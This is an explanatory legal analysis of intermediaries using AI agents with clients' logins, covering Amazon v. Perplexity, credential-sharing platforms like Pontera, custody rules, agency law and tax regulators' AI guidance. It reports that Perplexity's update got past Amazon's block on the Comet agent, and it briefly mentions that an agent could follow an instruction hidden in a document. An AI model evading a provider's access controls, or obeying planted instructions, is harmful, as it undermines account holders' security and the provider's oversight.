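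In its cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) recalled that Perplexity had agreed, after an earlier objection, to keep its shopping agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what happened next. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Perplexity also declined to have Comet send a label identifying the assistant, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

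Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Its case closely followed *Power Ventures*. Amazon argued that it had refused permission, that Perplexity knew this, and that the shoppers' consent could not replace Amazon's. Perplexity answered that it had never entered Amazon's computers and that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

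On 9 March 2026, the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, because it thought Amazon was likely to win. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central finding was that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the users had given. The order would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

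At the appeal hearing, the judges spent some time looking for a suitable comparison. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," said one of them, Eric Tung, according to Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. The case looked like *Power Ventures* if Perplexity was using the key, but not if the user was still opening the door while Perplexity gave directions.

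On 4 August the court chose the second description and cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or company. They considered an assistant, however advanced, to be a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, they concluded that the user had accessed the store with the tool's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

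To reach this result, the judges had to distinguish the older case, *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray notes that the court in that case assumed without much analysis that Power itself accessed Facebook's servers, and concentrated on whether it was authorised. The judges found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which concerned a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the platform's.

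The August ruling therefore does not change the rule on consent. The judges decided only that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. As ZwillGen points out, they did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had shown enough loss. If a company itself accesses a provider's computers, *Power Ventures* still applies in the Ninth Circuit, and the account holder's consent is not enough once the provider has told the company to stop.

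Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had failed to apply their own precedent and that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September.

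### What the rulings mean for an intermediary

The ruling helps agent vendors more than bookkeepers. If the agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who enters the account, then a bookkeeper who uses an agent is entering the client's account. Comet's users were shopping through their own Amazon accounts, but a bookkeeper works in someone else's, so the provider can ask whether it ever authorized the bookkeeper's access.

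Whether a bookkeeper's access counts as hacking depends a good deal on the login. A bookkeeper who signs in with the café's password after the provider has told the firm to stop is in much the same position as Power. One who has a proper delegate login but breaks a rule against using agents has a stronger defence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, using a forbidden agent on a ledger that the bookkeeper may open is probably not hacking, but neither Amazon ruling dealt with an intermediary.

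Where the agent runs matters too. A bookkeeping agent that contacts a ledger company directly from its vendor's servers lacks the feature that protected Perplexity. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may treat such a design differently, and that more autonomous agents might also change the result. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", one of several such limits quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. An agent that connects through the provider's API avoids most of the problem if it stays within the scope of its token and the API's terms.

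### What a provider can still do through its terms

A provider that can't use the hacking law can still enforce its contract. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon remained free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose comments follow McCarthy's article, warns that Amazon might now have claims against those users instead of Perplexity. An intermediary's client could face the same risk. The client accepted the provider's terms, so the client may be the one in breach when a bookkeeper's or assistant's agent violates them.

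Breach-of-contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

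Most providers won't need to go to court, because they can block the agent. Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Perplexity's earlier win on the meaning of "access" had not given it, or anyone else, a right to make Amazon serve its agent.

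### Advertising accounts and mailboxes

For the marketing agency and the personal assistant, the client's permission is also separate from the account provider's. Google, for example, runs both a large advertising platform and a large email service, and has handled outside software differently in each.

Google's advertising terms have long barred customers from using automated means to collect advertising data from its sites, except where Google expressly permits it. Its API is the permitted route. A developer applies for access through a manager account, and someone with access to the advertiser's account must also approve the connection. An agency's bidding agent can have Google's permission to use the API and still have no right to change a particular advertiser's bids. If the agent clicks through the website instead, the agency can't rely on its API permission.

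Google's rules for Gmail focus on the sensitivity of the data. Google classes permission to read a whole mailbox as restricted, and a developer offering an application to the public normally needs Google's approval before asking users for it. If the application sends mail data through the developer's servers, it generally needs an outside security assessment as well. Google also limits what the developer can do with the messages. An employer that uses Google's business service can block outside applications.

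These checks mostly cover the developer and its product. They don't establish that the advertiser wanted an agent to set its bids, or that the employer knows an agent is answering the mail. A personal assistant could connect an approved product to the employer's mailbox and satisfy Google without asking the employer. With HMRC, the usual worry is that the client agrees and the provider doesn't, but here the provider can easily agree when the client hasn't.

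### Whether security is an excuse to shut out rivals

Critics of these restrictions suspect that providers cite security as a pretext for limiting competition. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, including Rufus, which recommends products, and "Buy For Me", which shops across other brands (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). It also earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

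Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but others have made similar points. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" and not just its back end. The Ninth Circuit thought the injunction would "impair consumer choice". Some of Amazon's own objections to Muse also have little to do with security, such as its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

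A broad right to refuse could also affect people who aren't competitors. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the Perplexity case about journalists and researchers who study online platforms. Their tools often depend on volunteers who share access to their accounts. If a platform's objection were enough to make that access hacking, the platform could obstruct investigations of itself.

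Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. It blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says users' details go into secure storage and Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

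The security concern is real whatever Amazon's motives are. A browser agent carries out transactions as the user, which requires a lot of trust, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out. If someone tricks the agent or takes it over, the provider sees only a customer behaving oddly. HMRC also bans software that acts as the user in this way, though it has no shop or advertising business to protect, so a provider can have good reasons for such a rule other than blocking a rival.

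But HMRC also offers another means of access, which thousands of software providers use. Security is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves and work without passwords, but a much weaker reason to refuse an agent that does both. Perplexity's refusal to label Comet made it harder for Amazon to protect its customers, though the label would also have made it easy for Amazon to block Comet. An agency should watch for the same conflict of interest on an advertising platform that sells its own automated bidding and also decides which outside bidding agents can connect.

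## When holding a client's login counts as control of the client's money

A financial adviser in the United States who has a client's password may legally count as controlling the client's money without having moved any of it. Investment-adviser law calls this control *custody*. Custody brings extra duties even if neither the client nor the account provider objects to the adviser having the login.

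This was a problem before anyone gave an AI agent a login. Since 2023, state regulators have been arguing over Pontera, a company that stores savers' logins so that their advisers can manage their retirement accounts. Pontera's role is much like an agent vendor's.

### What custody means

The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) defines custody as holding client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, "or having any authority to obtain possession of them". An adviser who holds no client money therefore still has custody if they have the authority to obtain it.

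The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the larger advisers, has applied this to passwords. *Five Most Frequent Compliance Topics*, the SEC's 2017 alert about failings that its examiners kept finding, covers custody. According to the passage that NAPA quotes, online access may count as custody when it "provides the adviser with the ability to withdraw funds and securities". A login that only shows balances wouldn't meet that description, but one that can also send money out may, even if the adviser never uses it that way.

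The SEC tightened the custody rule in 2009 after the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who controlled his clients' funds. A rule that applied only after an adviser had withdrawn funds would come too late to prevent a theft, and nobody outside the firm can see whether an adviser who has the power to withdraw them intends to use it.

Custody is legal, but having it without the required safeguards is itself a fraudulent practice under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules* gives the main requirements. The adviser must generally keep the assets with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or broker, and make sure that clients receive notices about their holdings. An independent public accountant must also examine the assets every year without warning.

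That surprise examination typically cost $15,000 to $50,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Got client passwords?* (2017). An adviser who held passwords for 30 clients would pay $500 to about $1,670 per client each year. It is cheaper for the adviser to use their own restricted login, offered by some account providers, that shows the account without giving control of the assets.

### How Pontera reaches a retirement account

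Many American employees save for retirement through their employer in an account called a 401(k). The employer chooses the company that runs it, so the account is usually outside the systems that the employee's own adviser uses. Advisers call such an account "held-away". They could read the client's statements and tell the client what to buy, or take the client's password and risk having custody.

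Pontera offered another way, which InvestmentNews' *Missouri finalizes rule barring advisors from using Pontera and other credential-sharing tools* (2026) describes:

1. The client types the 401(k) login into Pontera and gives the adviser permission to use the account.
2. The adviser signs in to Pontera with a separate login and looks at the client's investments.
3. The adviser orders a change, such as moving money from one fund to another.
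4. Pontera signs in to the 401(k) provider's website as the client and makes the change.

This is impersonation, with the adviser as the intermediary. The employer is also a party, because its retirement plan's rules may bar outside advisers.

Oregon's regulator believes that such a platform charges the adviser 0.25% to 0.30% of the account's value each year, or $500 to $600 on a $200,000 account. Some advisers pass only that cost on to the client, while others charge their full advisory fee.

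### Why some states object

Smaller advisers register with their state instead of the SEC. Washington's regulators warned the advisers they oversee about Pontera in late 2023. Missouri followed in May 2024, Nebraska and Ohio in March 2025, and Colorado in May 2025, according to *Compliance Corner*. Oregon and Michigan have published similar notices. The states raise two main legal objections, and only one depends on whether anybody can withdraw money.

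The first objection is to advisers using the client's login at all. Washington Securities Division's *Notice Regarding the Use of Third-Party Platforms to Manage Held-Away Assets* (2025) cites a state rule against entering a client's account with the client's own username and password. An adviser who uses one of these platforms never sees the password, but a second rule forbids advisers to do through someone else what they may not do themselves. The division concluded that using such a platform was "likely" a dishonest or unethical practice.

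Nebraska and Colorado have equivalent rules. In its *2026 Investment Adviser Examination Priorities*, the Colorado Division of Securities counts an adviser as sharing credentials if the adviser asks clients to give their logins to a platform that has no agreement with the custodian. This objection doesn't depend on a power to withdraw money, so it can apply to software that only reads accounts, and Colorado has also criticised view-only platforms.

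The other objection is that the adviser may have custody of the client's money. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Unlicensed third-party digital platforms and held away accounts* (2025) warns that advisers can't rely on a platform's marketing to determine this. They should read the power of attorney and the client's agreements with the platform and the custodian. If a platform adds the adviser as an authorised user of the account, the adviser needs to know whether that includes the power to withdraw money, "whether used or not".

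The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance's *Investment Adviser Use of Services to Manage, Trade, and Bill on Assets* quotes a wider definition of custody than the federal one. That definition includes the "ability to appropriate" client funds, which could cover an adviser who could take the money without permission.

Michigan is more cautious. The *Investment Advisor Held Away Account Access Advisory* from its Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs says that the platforms don't appear to let advisers withdraw money, but that using one "may or may not" break state law, depending on the details. It is more definite that clients take a risk by sharing their logins, because many custodians' agreements release the custodian from liability if they do. The custodian could then owe nothing to a client whose money is stolen.

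Michigan also describes an unnamed platform that encouraged clients to replace their phone number with one that forwards one-time codes to both the client and the adviser. If the codes go to the platform instead of the client, the client may take longer to notice an intruder. Oregon adds that impersonating clients may disrupt the custodian's checks for money laundering.

### Pontera's defence

White, Pontera's policy director, writes in *How Pontera supports advisors and protects retirement savers* that the company's limited power of attorney excludes withdrawals, transfers and changes to contributions or beneficiaries. According to White, advisers can only view and rebalance an account, and Pontera doesn't add them as authorised users. If that is right, the claim that these advisers have custody looks weak, at least under the federal definition.

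Pontera's software and its power of attorney rule out withdrawals, but they don't remove the risk from the stored login, which may still let whoever holds it do anything the client can do. The 401(k) provider doesn't know about either restriction, so a thief who stole the login from Pontera could ignore both.

To address that risk, Pontera encrypts logins and keeps a record of advisers' actions that nobody can edit. Pontera (2025) also promises to reimburse clients for losses from unauthorised activity through its platform. The promise covers a client's other accounts at the same institution if they share the login. This is generous, but it also confirms that one password can expose more than the retirement account.

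Pontera's promise to cover losses excludes, among other things, taxes, legal fees and the adviser's own investment decisions. Pontera uses its own logs to judge whether a loss came through its platform, and may ask the client to sign a release before it pays. The promise also depends on Pontera having the money. Michigan points out that platforms not registered under securities law don't have to meet the capital requirements that apply to registered firms.

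Pontera also argues that it helps savers who would otherwise go without help. White says the median American family with retirement accounts has half its net worth in them. Before Pontera, he says, advisers left these accounts alone, gave occasional advice or took the client's password, and none of these left a proper record. Pontera is plainly better than an adviser keeping a client's password in a desk drawer.

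Texas and Rhode Island have issued guidance that allows advisers to manage held-away accounts through a platform if they investigate it, tell clients about it and act in clients' interests. InvestmentNews' *Pontera insists no 'gray area' in supporting advice for 401(k) investors* (2025) reports that Rhode Island bars advisers from using clients' passwords themselves and suggests they use a platform that withholds the passwords from them. Washington State, however, considers using such a platform an indirect way of breaking the password rule.

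In the same article, Pontera's chief business officer, Dave Goldman, says that the minority of states with other guidance don't address what Pontera offers. That is hard to accept, because Washington describes the same arrangement step by step and Colorado named the company.

### Fidelity, Schwab and the missing connection

Fidelity, the largest 401(k) provider, began blocking these logins in 2024. Pontera accused Fidelity of anticompetitive behaviour and of locking thousands of people out of their own accounts. Fidelity said the accusations had no merit and that Fidelity worked with many advisers under employers' oversight.

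Schwab, another large custodian, made some clients reset their logins in November 2025. Schwab said that sharing a login with an outside company might void its security guarantee, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab joins Fidelity in credential-sharing crackdown; Pontera escalates Fidelity blame* (2025).

An API connection would let Pontera work without passwords. It already has one with 401GO, a much smaller provider, and says Fidelity hasn't responded to its proposals. A person close to the matter told InvestmentNews that Pontera and Fidelity had met several times. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces, who write about advisers' technology, agree that sharing logins is a real problem but put much of the blame on 401(k) providers. They argue that some providers run outdated systems and others want to make it harder for savers to move their money elsewhere.

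Better technology wouldn't open every account. Absolute Capital, a Pontera competitor that connects to accounts with providers' agreement, says it can reach about 55% of people with a 401(k) and that the other 45% are in plans whose documents forbid outside access. Absolute Capital benefits when providers block Pontera, but if its figures are roughly right, employers are a large part of the obstacle.

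### Missouri's 2026 rule

Missouri turned its warning into a formal rule this year. Cohen (2026) reports in *Missouri bans advisors from using credential sharing to manage 401(k)s* that the state adopted its July proposal unchanged, despite objections from Pontera, several banking groups and the brokerage Stifel. Pontera had asked for an exemption where the client agrees, the platform encrypts the login and the adviser doesn't use or keep it. The state published its order on 15 October. The rule took effect on 30 November, under the schedule in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Missouri Register* (2026).

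The new clause in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Dishonest or Unethical Business Practices by Investment Advisers and Investment Adviser Representatives* (2026) is almost word for word the one that Washington and Colorado already had, although Cohen writes that Missouri appears to be the first state to put the ban into regulation. Missouri was the first to adopt it after hearing and rejecting the case for an exemption.

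The clause does not mention custodians that agree to the access, but Missouri's published reasons concern access "without the approval of the account custodian". Alex Barned of Absolute Capital therefore expects the state to permit access when the client, adviser and provider all know about it and consent.

The SEC had not taken a position on credential sharing by November, so advisers registered with it can still use Pontera where the provider allows it. The federal custody rule still applies to them. Pontera has also added a second service. *Pontera unveils non-discretionary advice tools in continued retirement platform buildout* (Almazora, 2026) describes it as a way to give 401(k) guidance when the adviser doesn't manage the account directly.

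### Custody when an AI agent has the login

Suppose a client enters an investment login into an agent vendor's product, and the adviser never sees the password. The login can be used to request withdrawals and to change the payout account (the bank account that receives them). The adviser wants the agent only to read statements and rebalance, and its prompt (its standing instructions) forbids it to change the payout details. Does the adviser have custody?

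An adviser whose AI agent has a client's full login probably has control of the client's money, though this is an inference from rules that regulators wrote for people and ordinary software. The definition covers indirect control, so having the vendor hold the password doesn't help much. The adviser directs the agent and can delete an instruction not to withdraw money as easily as they wrote it. Pontera gives advisers no button for withdrawals, but an agent with a full login can work out how to make a withdrawal from a request in plain English.

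The best counterargument is that "authority" means what the client has permitted, and this client has permitted only reading and rebalancing. Advisers made a similar argument in 2017. SEC staff had said an adviser could have custody because the client's agreement with the custodian allowed withdrawals, even if the adviser's own contract with the client ruled them out. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Joint Letter on the February 2017 SEC Guidance on Inadvertent Custody* replied that the contract between adviser and client restricts what the adviser is authorised to do.

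That is a reasonable reading of the word, and an adviser who took money in breach of the contract would be stealing it. But the custodian would still have paid out. A prompt is a weaker restriction than a contract because the client hasn't signed it and may never have seen it, so if SEC staff weren't satisfied with the contract, they are unlikely to be satisfied with the prompt. The adviser's position would be worse in Nebraska, where an "ability to appropriate" is enough.

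If the agent could change the payout account but not request a withdrawal, the client's next withdrawal would still go wherever the agent had chosen. SEC staff considered a similar situation in another 2017 letter, about clients' standing orders to pay third parties. They were willing to excuse advisers from the surprise examination only if the adviser could not change who received the money. This suggests that control of the payout details matters a good deal by itself.

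A prompt can also fail in ways that a contract can't. The agent may misunderstand it, or follow an instruction hidden in a document that someone sent the client. Better training could make these failures rarer, but it wouldn't settle the custody question, because even a perfectly obedient agent would follow a prompt that the adviser had changed.

The answer therefore depends mostly on who can lift the limit:

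| Where the limit is | Who can lift it | Custody for the adviser? (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the account provider's system, which rejects withdrawals and payout changes from this login | The provider, or the client through the provider | Probably not from this access |
| In the vendor's software, while the vendor holds a full login | The vendor, or a thief who gets the login | Disputed, as with Pontera |
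| In settings that the adviser controls | The adviser | Probably |
| In the agent's prompt | The adviser, or anyone who can mislead the agent | Probably |

Requiring a human check doesn't necessarily change whether an adviser controls a client's money. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) reports that Schwab's Lisa Salvi advises firms to set permissions and human review before agents touch client data. This is sensible and may well catch mistakes, but if the adviser approves the withdrawals, the adviser can still release the money. The check removes that power only if the provider requires the client's approval.

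An agent that uses the client's password only to read balances may break the password rules in Washington, Colorado and now Missouri, even if it doesn't give the adviser custody. Those rules don't prevent the agent from using a proper adviser login, but the adviser has custody if that login allows withdrawals.

Colorado's 2026 priorities include a separate section on generative AI, which covers data security, clients' consent, note-taking and investment recommendations. It doesn't cover agents that hold logins, so an adviser there has to rely on the general rules on passwords and custody.

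Schwab now blocks outside AI agents that try to sign in as clients, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it might see a particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). JPMorgan Chase also blocks outside agents from acting for its retail customers.

Schwab allows AI access through a connection it controls. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a small trial in which traders can connect one AI model. Schwab handles the sign-in and bars the model from moving money. Advisers who use Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors get read-only access, so rewriting the prompt wouldn't make that connection pay out money. Permission to trade isn't ordinarily custody either, even though an agent with that permission could lose a client's savings through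 bad trades.

Other providers set different limits. Robinhood announced in May that its customers could connect agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval for each transaction. It offers this to investors for their own accounts, but if an adviser directed an agent with the same powers on a client's account, the provider's system would no longer supply the missing limit on the adviser's control of the money, and the adviser would probably have custody again.

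## What an intermediary may hand over and what it must still do itself

Many bookkeepers never hold a client's money, but their clients still trust them with decisions. If a café's bookkeeper treats a builder's bill as a repair instead of an improvement, the café pays less tax this year and bears the risk that the decision was wrong. The law has long limited when someone in that position may delegate decisions. How those limits apply to an AI agent depends partly on what the intermediary owes the client.

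### Who owes loyalty as well as care

A *fiduciary* must put another person's interests before their own in the work they do for that person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An intermediary who does this is a fiduciary for that work, whatever their job title.

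A fiduciary's main duty is *loyalty*. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), this duty forbids an intermediary to profit from deals made for the client, help the other side in those deals, compete with the client, or use the client's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The duty of *care* requires the competence and diligence that others in the same line of work normally show.

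*Obedience* means following the client's lawful instructions and staying within the authority the client gave. No client can spell out everything, so the test is what the intermediary could reasonably believe the client wanted. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*: at 3 p.m., a boss hands an assistant a document that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. Paying $150 for a courier is probably within the assistant's authority, even though others charge $100 and $75.

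US investment advisers are fiduciaries by law. A bookkeeper who files returns and deals with the tax authority for the café probably is too, at least for that work. A bookkeeper who only keeps the ledger and sends the owner a monthly report may owe only the care that the contract and negligence law require. An auditor more clearly owes the client care but not loyalty, because auditors have to be independent of their clients.

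A marketing agency that spends a client's money through the client's own account is probably a fiduciary. Some agencies buy advertising space for themselves and resell it at a profit, and their contracts usually state that they aren't acting for the client. US law generally treats a personal assistant as a fiduciary of the employer. English law applies the term less readily, but still requires employees to be faithful to their employer. Contracts can narrow these duties.

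### When an intermediary may pass the work on

Under an old rule, someone who has accepted a task that calls for their judgement can't pass it to another person without authority. The café chose this bookkeeper, not someone the bookkeeper might find. In law, a *subagent* is a person whom an intermediary appoints to do the client's work, and the intermediary is responsible to the client for what the subagent does.

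Kolt explains that US law typically allows such an appointment in only two situations. The first is when the client's words or conduct give the intermediary good reason to believe that the client agrees. The second is an emergency in which the intermediary can't reach the client and has to act to protect the client's interests.

Clients often agree to delegation without saying so. In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), the English Court of Appeal accepted that permission can be inferred from the parties' conduct, the customs of the trade or the nature of the business. A café that hires a six-person bookkeeping firm can expect a junior to post some of the entries. Purely mechanical tasks, such as copying figures or delivering papers, have also generally been safe to pass on, because they don't require the judgement the client hired the bookkeeper for.

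An accounting firm can't yet rely much on custom to justify using AI agents. If only a tenth to a fifth of small firms were using them by the summer of 2026, a firm can hardly argue that every client expects one. It could much more easily argue that bank rules and online ledgers are customary.

The exception for routine tasks is also harder to apply to an agent than to a junior. Sorting 500 card payments is routine, but deciding how to treat a builder's bill among them may not be. A junior might stop and ask about the bill, while an agent may process all 500 payments in one run and leave no sign that one of them needed judgement.

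### Whether an agent is a tool or a subagent

The rule on subagents covers passing work to a person. A bookkeeper who uses a spreadsheet hasn't appointed anybody, so the rule may not apply to software.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program can't be anyone's representative in law because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. She considers the program an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a calculator, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. DeMott wrote this about twenty years ago, when programs were much simpler, but the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant in August.

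Desai and Riedl reach the same conclusion about modern agents. Agency begins with consent, which software can't give, and the legal penalties that keep human representatives honest don't deter it. They also see advantages in software, since a developer can build an agent that has little choice about reporting what it has done, while a person under the same duty can keep quiet.

Other scholars think the comparison with a calculator leaves out too much. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a spreadsheet recalculates when someone changes a formula, whereas an agent accepts a goal and chooses how to reach it. Kolt argues that people who use agents therefore face the problems that agency law was developed to manage. The agent may have information that its user lacks, it has discretion, and it can bring in other agents. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call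 AI systems "risky agents without intentions". Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that they would judge such systems by objective standards of conduct, including fiduciary standards where a system does a fiduciary's job.

Under present law, the software an intermediary uses is not a subagent. *Agents Aren't Agents* tests the idea on LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI agents pitch authors' books to publishers. A subagent would have to be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's. The software meets neither condition, because it has no assets to pay with and its developers' instructions override the author's. The paper concludes that LitAI must take full responsibility for whatever its software does.

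The tool view describes current law better, but it is a poor guide to how closely to supervise an agent. A bookkeeper who adds two numbers on a calculator knows what it will do, but one who uses an agent also hands over the choice of method. The comparison with a junior is therefore more useful for deciding what to check.

An agent vendor can be a subagent because a company is a person in law, while its software is not. A vendor that only supplies a product probably isn't a subagent. But if the vendor takes over the café's bookkeeping as a service and its own staff settle the difficult entries, the firm has passed the work to another business and needs the café's authority to do so.

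Some reformers would impose duties on vendors more generally. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes treating both the model's developer and the company offering the agent as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent while it works for someone else. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them. These are proposals, so for now a client would mainly hold the intermediary responsible.

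### What depends on the answer

The firm is responsible to the café on either view. The differences are narrower:

| Question | If the agent is a tool | If the agent were a subagent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the firm need the client's authority to use it? | Not under the rule on subagents, though confidentiality rules may still require permission | Yes, stated or implied |
| Whose mistake is a wrong entry? | The firm's own | The subagent's, and the firm answers for it |
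| Could the firm argue that the agent was acting outside its job? | No | Possibly, against some claims by outsiders |
| Does the agent itself owe the client loyalty? | No | Yes, though nobody could enforce this against software |

In the third row, the simpler label is the stricter one for the firm, which may seem surprising. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott explains that the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse.

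A bookkeeper who treats the agent as a tool still has to exercise judgement, because that is what the café hired the bookkeeper to do. If the bookkeeper accepts whatever the software produces, the firm has failed to do the work with proper care, even if it hasn't appointed a subagent.

### What professional regulators require

Tax regulators have largely avoided the question of what an agent is. They hold the practitioner responsible for the work, whatever software produced it.

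In the United States, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) disciplines tax practitioners under Circular 230, the Treasury's conduct rules for people who practise before the IRS. It issued Alert 2026-19, on the use of AI, on 24 June. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes its passages on several of the rules. Three of them deal with care, competence and supervision:

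- Section 10.22 requires due diligence in preparing and filing returns. OPR takes this to mean that practitioners must "thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before sending them to a client or the IRS, and must verify the facts, citations and calculations.
- Section 10.35 requires competence. OPR now includes in this an understanding of how an AI system produces its content, what can go wrong, and whether the output is suitable for the task.
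- Section 10.36 applies to whoever is in charge of a firm's tax practice. They must take reasonable steps to put adequate procedures in place, and OPR can discipline them if they fail to do so through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence.

Whether an agent counts as a person may matter under section 10.22. The section presumes that practitioners were diligent if they relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An owner who relied on a well-supervised junior can use this presumption. If software isn't a person, an owner who relied on an agent probably can't use it and has to show diligence in some other way.

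Since an appeals court ruled against the IRS in 2014, Circular 230 has generally not applied to people who only prepare returns and have no professional licence, a group that may include some bookkeepers.

Australia's regulator covers agents more directly. The Tax Practitioners Board's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and the Code of Professional Conduct* (TPB(GS) 55/2026), issued on 22 July 2026, explains how existing duties apply to AI, including software that may act for its user without continuous human intervention. Section 35 of the 2024 conduct rules requires practitioners to supervise "each entity" that provides tax services on their behalf and to make sure it has the right knowledge and skills. The Board lists this duty as relevant to AI but doesn't say whether an agent counts as an entity.

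Section 40 requires practitioners to document and enforce a system of quality management. The Board wants them to verify AI content at each step of the work, have a way to challenge the results, and record what they did. It also accepts that reasonable care has no set formula. The care required depends on the service, whether the practitioner reviewed the output before relying on it, and whether the task needed independent verification, particularly if it was outside the practitioner's expertise.

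In the UK, several professional bodies share a code of conduct for tax work (PCRT), and in January they added guidance on AI. ACCA's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026) tells members to treat AI output as if a less experienced junior had prepared it, and to check it in proportion to the risk. Members need training in the tool they use and must be able to explain to a client how they reached a conclusion.

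Comparing an agent to a junior helps a reviewer treat its work with the right amount of suspicion, but a junior who is out of their depth will often say so. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to express too much confidence in wrong answers, so an agent's assurance that an entry is correct is weak evidence that it is.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3 similarly requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that help from nonlawyers is compatible with the lawyers' professional duties. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, which fits outside services better. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' supervisory duties to generative AI. Several state bars have applied their existing rules on competence, supervision and confidentiality to AI, according to National Law Review.

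### A return that nobody read

Suppose the bookkeeping agent prepares the café's quarterly tax return, finds nothing unusual and files it before anyone at the firm has opened it. If the firm's tax work falls under Circular 230, the firm has clearly failed to do the review that OPR expects, even if every figure is right. An Australian firm would struggle to show that it had checked the work at each step.

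The UK guidance discusses software that can prepare and submit a return, with human review as an optional setting. ACCA advises members to learn which steps the software automates and to review the data and the draft before submission. It lists this as a possible safeguard and doesn't ban submitting unread returns outright. But a member who turned off the review and then filed an incorrect return would find that choice hard to defend.

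The firm might reply that its staff had already checked the ledger and that the return only added up the entries. This is a fair point about a simple sales tax return, though someone still has to check that the software used the right period and ledger. The point is much weaker if the agent also decided which costs the café could deduct.

The firm also can't rely on the café's owner to do the reading. US taxpayers declare that they have examined their income tax returns, but many sign because they trust their preparer. The owner hired the firm partly because they couldn't do that check themselves.

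Reading the returns doesn't take very long either. With 80 clients filing quarterly, at 20 minutes a return, it would come to about 107 hours a year, or 18 hours for each of the firm's six people.

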